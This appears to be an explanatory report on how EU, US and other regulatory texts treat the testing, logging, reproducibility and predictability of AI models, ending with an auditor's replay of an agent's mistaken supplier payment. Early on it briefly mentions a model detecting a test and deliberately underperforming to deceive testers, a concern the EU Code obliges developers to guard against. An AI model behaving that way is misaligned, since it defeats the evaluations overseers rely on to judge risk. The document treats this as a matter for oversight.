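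External validity means that test results represent the model's behaviour outside the test, so it is the closest of the three to predictability. A developer may demonstrate it by documenting the test environment, how it differs from real use, and how varied it is. This is fairly weak evidence, because a developer could describe every difference accurately without knowing whether the model misbehaves twice or twenty times as often in real use. Deployment simulation provides stronger evidence because it compares forecast rates with real ones.

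Other parts of the Code partly make up for this weakness. Developers must use methods that reduce the risk of a model deceiving its testers, and the Code's definition of deception includes a model detecting a test and deliberately doing worse. Developers must also update the risk report they gave the AI Office if they have reason to believe the safety case in it no longer holds, for example because new developments have undermined the external validity of their tests.

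### What an outside evaluator can see

Under the Code, a developer must give evaluation teams adequate access to the model. Where appropriate, this includes the model's logits, activations and written reasoning, and the version with the fewest safeguards. Teams should also get the system prompt, earlier test results, enough computing power to repeat tests, and enough time. Samwald and colleagues consider at least 20 business days appropriate for most tests.

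An evaluator can use logits to calculate the probability of a rare short answer without drawing thousands of samples. The evaluator can also use activations to check fingerprints of the calculation, which would help confirm that the model under test is the one on the market.

The Code requires outside evaluators as well as the developer's own teams, with two exceptions. Outside evaluators are not required if the model is at least as safe as an earlier one that has been through the full process, or if the developer searched early and found nobody qualified. In the second case, the developer must allow for the extra uncertainty when deciding whether the risk is acceptable.

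The developer's report to the AI Office must include at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant test. From five samples, a reader can see what the questions looked like and how the grading worked, but is unlikely to see a rare failure. If a model fails on 1 percent of questions, the chance that five random samples include a failure is 1 − 0.99⁵, or about 5 percent. The AI Office can ask for more samples, and 300 would raise the chance to 95 percent.

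The Code requires developers to report the chain of events in a serious incident and analyse its root cause. The analysis must describe the outputs that contributed to the incident and the factors behind them, including the inputs. The first report is due two days after the developer learns of the model's involvement in a serious disruption of critical infrastructure. The deadline is five days for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death, and fifteen for other serious harm. The root-cause analysis is due with the final report, within 60 days of the developer resolving the incident. Developers must keep the documentation for at least five years.

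Samwald and colleagues explain that developers need to start collecting this information before anything goes wrong, because it "may be lost, overwritten, or fragmented" by the time a company hears of an incident. Bitwise reproducibility can't fill such a gap. If an agent acted on a database entry that somebody has since changed, rerunning the agent with the same seed won't restore the old entry.

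### Logging and accuracy under the AI Act

The AI Act has separate rules for high-risk systems. Annex III lists sensitive uses, such as hiring and credit scoring, and Annex I covers products that already fall under EU safety law, such as medical devices. Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules* reports that the EU postponed these rules in July 2026. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 12*, the duty to keep logs now begins on December 2, 2027 for Annex III systems and on August 2, 2028 for Annex I systems.

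Article 12 of the EU AI Act requires a high-risk system to be able to record events automatically throughout its lifetime. The logs must help people notice when the system becomes risky or changes substantially, and help them monitor it in use. For systems that identify people remotely from their faces or other physical features, the logs must contain specific information, including the start and end of each use and the input that produced a match.

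*Record-keeping* points out that, for all other systems, the Act gives no specific guidance on what data to record, so logs can vary greatly in usefulness. One hiring system might record only the time, the applicant's number and the decision, while another might also save the model version and the full text the model received. Both logs would show that the system rejected a certain applicant on a given day, but an auditor could investigate the reason only with the second log.

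According to BAUER GROUP's *Record-Keeping*, a company's draft compliance handbook, organisations that use a high-risk system must keep its logs for at least six months. An applicant who learns of a mistake after eight months may therefore find that the logs have been deleted.

Article 15 of the Act requires high-risk systems to reach an appropriate level of accuracy and robustness and to perform consistently in these respects throughout their lifetime. It also requires the instructions for use to state the accuracy and how the developer measured it. Here, too, consistency concerns performance. A system whose wording varies from run to run but whose error rate stays at 2 percent would be more consistent in this sense than a deterministic system whose error rate rises from 2 to 6 percent after an update. Buyers can also treat the published accuracy as a forecast and compare it with their own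 results.

### State laws in the United States

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers of advanced models to publish safety frameworks and report critical safety incidents within 15 days. It also protects whistleblowers. New York's RAISE Act takes effect on January 1, 2027. *New York RAISE Act* (The Paypers, 2026) reports that the law will require developers with annual revenue above $500 million to publish frameworks and report critical safety incidents within 72 hours. Fines can reach $1 million for a first violation.

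Illinois's SB 315 also takes effect at the start of 2027. According to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026), it is the first state law to require annual independent audits of large developers, starting in 2028.

These duties mainly make companies' safety claims verifiable. Outsiders can compare a company's conduct with its published framework, and an auditor can examine evidence the public can't see. If a company promises in its framework to test whether every new model can help with biological weapons, the auditor needs the dates, model versions and logs of those tests. The auditor needs bit-identical outputs only if the company promised them or based another claim on them.

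### Guidance on measuring models

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published a draft of NIST AI 800-2, its voluntary guide to automated tests of language models, in January 2026. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* invited comments until March 31. A July 2026 document by an international group of government bodies still cited the guide as an initial public draft.

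That document, the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science's *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), is the most practical of these texts. The network, whose ten members include the EU, Japan, Kenya, the United Kingdom and the United States, wrote it for outside evaluators. It warns them that outputs vary even at temperature zero, partly because the provider's servers process requests in batches. It advises them to ask each question several times and report the uncertainty, and does not require providers to eliminate the variation.

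The network also says evaluators should save full logs of the model's inputs and outputs, and of any second model that graded the answers, not just a summary score. They should also record the model version, the company that served it, every setting, the prompt templates, and the commit hash, which identifies the exact version of the testing software. The network warns that without these details, nobody may be able to interpret or reproduce the logs later. Missing material of this kind was a major reason Angermeir and colleagues could run only five of the 18 software studies they tried to repeat.

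The name of the serving company belongs on the list because two companies may run the same model with different quantization or input length limits. The network suggests comparing a first batch of results with the developer's published scores and investigating any large gap. This would reveal a badly configured server, but probably not a slight reduction in quality. Token-DiFR would be a more sensitive check where the weights are public.

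Evaluators often try many prompts to get the best performance out of a model. On predictability, the network advises them to report the final score on questions they didn't use for this tuning. Suppose a tester tries 20 prompts on the same 100 questions, and the model's true accuracy is 70 percent with every prompt. If the results are independent, the best of the 20 scores will be about 78 percent on average, just by luck. Rerunning the winning prompt on a deterministic server would give the same inflated score, so the tester would need new questions to find out that the prompt was no better than the others.

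### Accuracy on the test and accuracy beyond it

NIST's *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* introduces NIST AI 800-3, a February 2026 publication that separates two quantities people often report as a single "accuracy". Benchmark accuracy is how well a model does on the questions in a particular test. Generalized accuracy is how well it would do on the larger set of similar questions that the test questions might have come from.

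What repeated runs and determinism can contribute depends on the kind of accuracy being measured. The table gives the standard error of the score, in percentage points, for each kind on the earlier hypothetical test of 1,000 questions. In that test, the model's chances of answering correctly are spread evenly between 0 and 1.

| How the tester runs the model | Benchmark accuracy | Generalized accuracy |
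|---|---|---|
| One sampled answer per question | 1.3 | 1.6 |
| Ten sampled answers per question | 0.4 | 1.0 |
| Greedy decoding on a deterministic server | 0 | 1.6 |

On a deterministic server, one run of a model with greedy decoding gives its exact accuracy on the benchmark, but estimates its accuracy on similar questions no better than a single sampled run would. A company that buys a model to answer its customers' questions cares about accuracy on questions outside the benchmark, so an exactly repeatable benchmark score could give it false confidence.

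NIST analysed 22 leading models on three benchmarks and found that some pairs differed significantly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalized accuracy. A vendor could therefore truthfully say that its model beat a rival's on a test, even though a customer would have little reason to expect better answers to similar questions.

NIST recommends considering generalized linear mixed models to get more information from the same data. Like item response theory, these estimate an ability for each AI model and a difficulty for each question. They can give narrower margins of error than simple averages, but only if their additional assumptions about the questions are right.

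They also separate variation between questions from variation between repeated answers to the same question. The AI models averaged about 83 percent on two sets of reasoning problems, one about simple tables and one about logical fallacies. Some table questions were much harder than others, whereas the fallacy questions were more alike in difficulty but had less consistent answers from run to run. Asking a question again would therefore be more useful for catching mistakes on the fallacies than on the tables.

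Reviewers can't rely on intuition to predict which questions a model will get wrong. On GPQA-Diamond, a test of advanced science questions, NIST found only a weak relationship between the difficulty ratings the question writers assigned and how difficult the questions were for models. It notes that the writers' ratings may also be poor guides to what people find difficult.

Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026), by the researchers behind the agent reliability tests, argues that repeated runs should be a basic requirement of a test rather than an optional setting that evaluators weigh against cost. It also asks NIST to treat transcripts, the full records of what an agent did, as a prerequisite for evaluating the agent's safety.

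Their own work supports the request. They checked transcripts of the airline agents against a list of rules and found that incorrect charges and refunds were the most common violation across all the models, which the final scores would not have shown. The transcripts came from a test with simulated customers, so the ranking of violations may differ in a real company, which would need its own transcripts to find out.

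The Princeton researchers also want anyone making claims about an agent to state whether a person will supervise it. An agent that is right 90 percent of the time may be useful to a clerk who reviews its suggestions, but unacceptable if it makes payments alone. NIST has since drafted a guide that, according to ANSI's *NIST Seeks Comments on New AI Evaluation Framework* (2026), sets out a four-stage method for building tests around an organisation's own objectives instead of relying on standard ones.

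### What bank supervisors require

In April 2026, three federal agencies replaced the main American guidance on banks' models, which dated from 2011. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, announced the change in *Model Risk Management* (2026), which says the new guidance excludes generative and agentic AI because they are novel and changing rapidly. The guidance is also unenforceable, and banks will not face supervisory criticism for not following it. It therefore does not support the claim by Khatchadourian and Franco, who based their case for identical outputs on banking, that regulators demand proof that repeated runs match.

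The guidance also excludes simple "deterministic rule-based processes" from its definition of a model, as long as no statistical, economic or financial theory underlies them. A language model with repeatable answers wouldn't qualify for this exclusion, because it would still use statistics to turn text into an answer.

The American Banker opinion article *Regulatory silence on generative AI isn't a license for inaction* argues that banks remain responsible for the risks of the AI they use. Federal supervisors announced in April that they would soon ask for information about banks' use of AI, including generative models and agents. By June, regulators were asking about AI in routine examinations, according to PYMNTS's *Bank Regulators Probe Industry Use of AI* (2026), which cites Reuters.

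In September, the umbrella group for state bank supervisors published questions, documents and risk tiers that examiners can use. Pape (2026) reports in *State bank examiners get a playbook for inspecting AI* that state agencies supervise about 79 percent of American banks. These materials could therefore influence practice even though the federal guidance leaves out generative AI.

Federal examiners also have a framework (OCC, 2026), which uses the term "Super Intelligence" and covers everyday uses such as credit decisions, payments and fraud detection. It has separate sections on human control, testing, outside suppliers, and documentation and auditability. A bank preparing for an examination would therefore do well to have test results and records ready, whether or not its model gives the same answer each time.

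### The closest thing to a rule for identical answers

The draft Annex 22 for medicines factories would allow only models that repeat their outputs exactly. This comes closest to legally requiring identical answers, though the European Medicines Agency has reopened the question. Suzuki found no such rule for medical devices.

None of the EU, NIST, network or US banking texts described above sets such a condition. A company that tells customers it must run its model at temperature zero "for compliance" should be able to name the rule that requires it. Customers may still have good reasons, such as the risk of a wrong payment, to ask for repeatable answers in a contract.

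### An agent sends a wrong payment

Suppose a building firm uses an agent to pay its suppliers. On March 3, a timber company sends an invoice for €4,800, the first instalment on a large order. The agent looks up the supplier in the firm's database, which shows €48,000 outstanding on the whole order, and pays that amount instead. Nobody notices until an auditor goes through the accounts in October.

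The auditor's questions concern different properties, and each needs its own records.

| Question | Property | Records that answer it |
|---|---|---|
| Did the agent make the payment, and who had authorised it to do so? | Verifiability of the record | The bank's transaction record, the agent's action log, its permissions |
| Was €48,000 the wrong amount? | Verifiable correctness | The invoice and the contract |
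| What had the agent read before it paid? | Reproducibility of the input | The system prompt, messages, stored memory and every tool result |
| Did the approved model write the payment instruction? | Inference verification | The model version, provider, settings and seed, with fingerprints or a proof if available |
| Would the same input lead to the same payment again? | Reproducibility of the output | All the inputs and settings, plus the serving software and hardware |
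| How often will the agent make this kind of mistake? | Predictability | Results on many invoices, earlier forecasts and a count of past errors |
| Does the proposed fix work? | Predictability | Results on the same cases and on new ones, before and after the change |

The auditor can answer the first two questions without running any model, because the bank's record shows where the money went and the invoice shows how much the firm owed. A simple program could have checked the payment against the invoice on March 3 and stopped it, whether or not the agent's outputs were repeatable.

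For the third question, the auditor needs the database entry as it was when the agent read it in March. Many companies would have only the current entry. An agent that only pays invoices probably isn't a high-risk system under the AI Act, so Article 12 may not require the firm to log anything. Even if it did, the six-month minimum for keeping logs would have expired in September.

Answering the fourth question may depend on the provider. If the firm's software requested a model by an alias, the name in the log doesn't show which version answered. A dated version name narrows this down, but the auditor still has to trust that the provider ran that version. With a seed, the saved text and public weights, the auditor could use Token-DiFR to check the claim. However, a short payment instruction contains few tokens, so the check might miss a small change.

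The answer to the sixth question matters most for future payments. The auditor cannot get it from any record of this one payment, because it depends on how well the agent handles other invoices, including ones unlike any the firm has received.

### Replaying the payment after the accounts have changed

By October, the database shows a balance of zero, because the mistaken payment covered everything still owed on the order. If the auditor gave the agent the old invoice and let it use the live database, the agent would see the zero balance and might refuse to pay. The auditor could then wrongly conclude that the March payment was a rare accident. A live rerun would also be dangerous, because the agent might pay the supplier again.

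A replay avoids both problems by disconnecting the agent from the real tools:

1. The auditor restores the system prompt, the messages and the stored memory from March 3, including the date the agent received.
2. The model writes its first action, such as a request to look up the supplier.
3. The replay software compares this action with the one in the log. If they match, it returns the saved result from March instead of contacting the database.
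4. The process repeats until the model writes the payment instruction, which the software records but does not send.

The replay works only while the log contains a result for each request the model makes. If the model searches for the contract this time but didn't in March, the software has no saved result to return. Suppose the original run took 12 steps, and each step on an ordinary server has a 5 percent chance of producing a different action. The replay would then follow the original route to the payment only 54 percent of the time (0.95¹²). On a bitwise reproducible server with the original seed, it would do so every time.

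An exact match also provides evidence that the log is complete. If somebody had deleted a message from the manager saying "pay them everything we owe", the model would be given a different text and would probably write something different. A match doesn't show that the saved tool results are true. If the database had been wrong in March, or if someone had forged the entry and then recorded the agent's response to it, the replay would still succeed. To check that the entry is true, the auditor has to compare it with the database's own history or the supplier's books.

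The replay shows that the agent could make this payment from this information, but it doesn't explain the mistake. The €48,000 balance is the most obvious possible cause, so the auditor might remove it from the saved result and replay the run with the same seed. If the agent then pays €4,800, that wouldn't be enough to show that the balance caused the mistake, because any edit changes the model's calculation, and even an irrelevant one might change what the agent does. If the agent makes the mistake in only 12 percent of sampled runs and the edited run is effectively a new random sample, the mistake would disappear 88 percent of the time regardless of what the auditor removed.

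The auditor should therefore compare rates over many seeds. If the agent pays too much in 24 of 200 runs with the balance in place and in 1 of 200 without it, chance alone is very unlikely to explain the difference. The runs don't have to be bitwise reproducible, although saved seeds would let the auditor return to any of the 24 and read what went wrong. The auditor also needs a way to handle actions that are not in the March log. The firm could restore a copy of the whole database from a backup, or have another model simulate the tools, as OpenAI did with its coding agent, though the simulation may be wrong.

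The 12 percent overpayment rate applies only to this invoice, so to predict future losses, the firm also has to know how common such invoices are. If 3 percent of its invoices are instalments and the agent pays too much on 12 percent of those, the firm should expect about 36 overpayments in every 10,000 invoices. The auditor can check this forecast against the firm's past payments, and the firm can use it to decide whether a person should approve every instalment.

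A customer of a hosted model can, on its own, save the prompts, tool results and settings, back up its database, and ask for a dated model version. It can't make the provider's servers deterministic or keep a retired model running. The EU Code gives evaluators access to study systemic risks, not to settle a dispute over one payment. A firm that expects to need exact replays would have to run an open-weight model on its own machines or get a contract in which the provider agrees to support replays and to keep the old version available for a set period.
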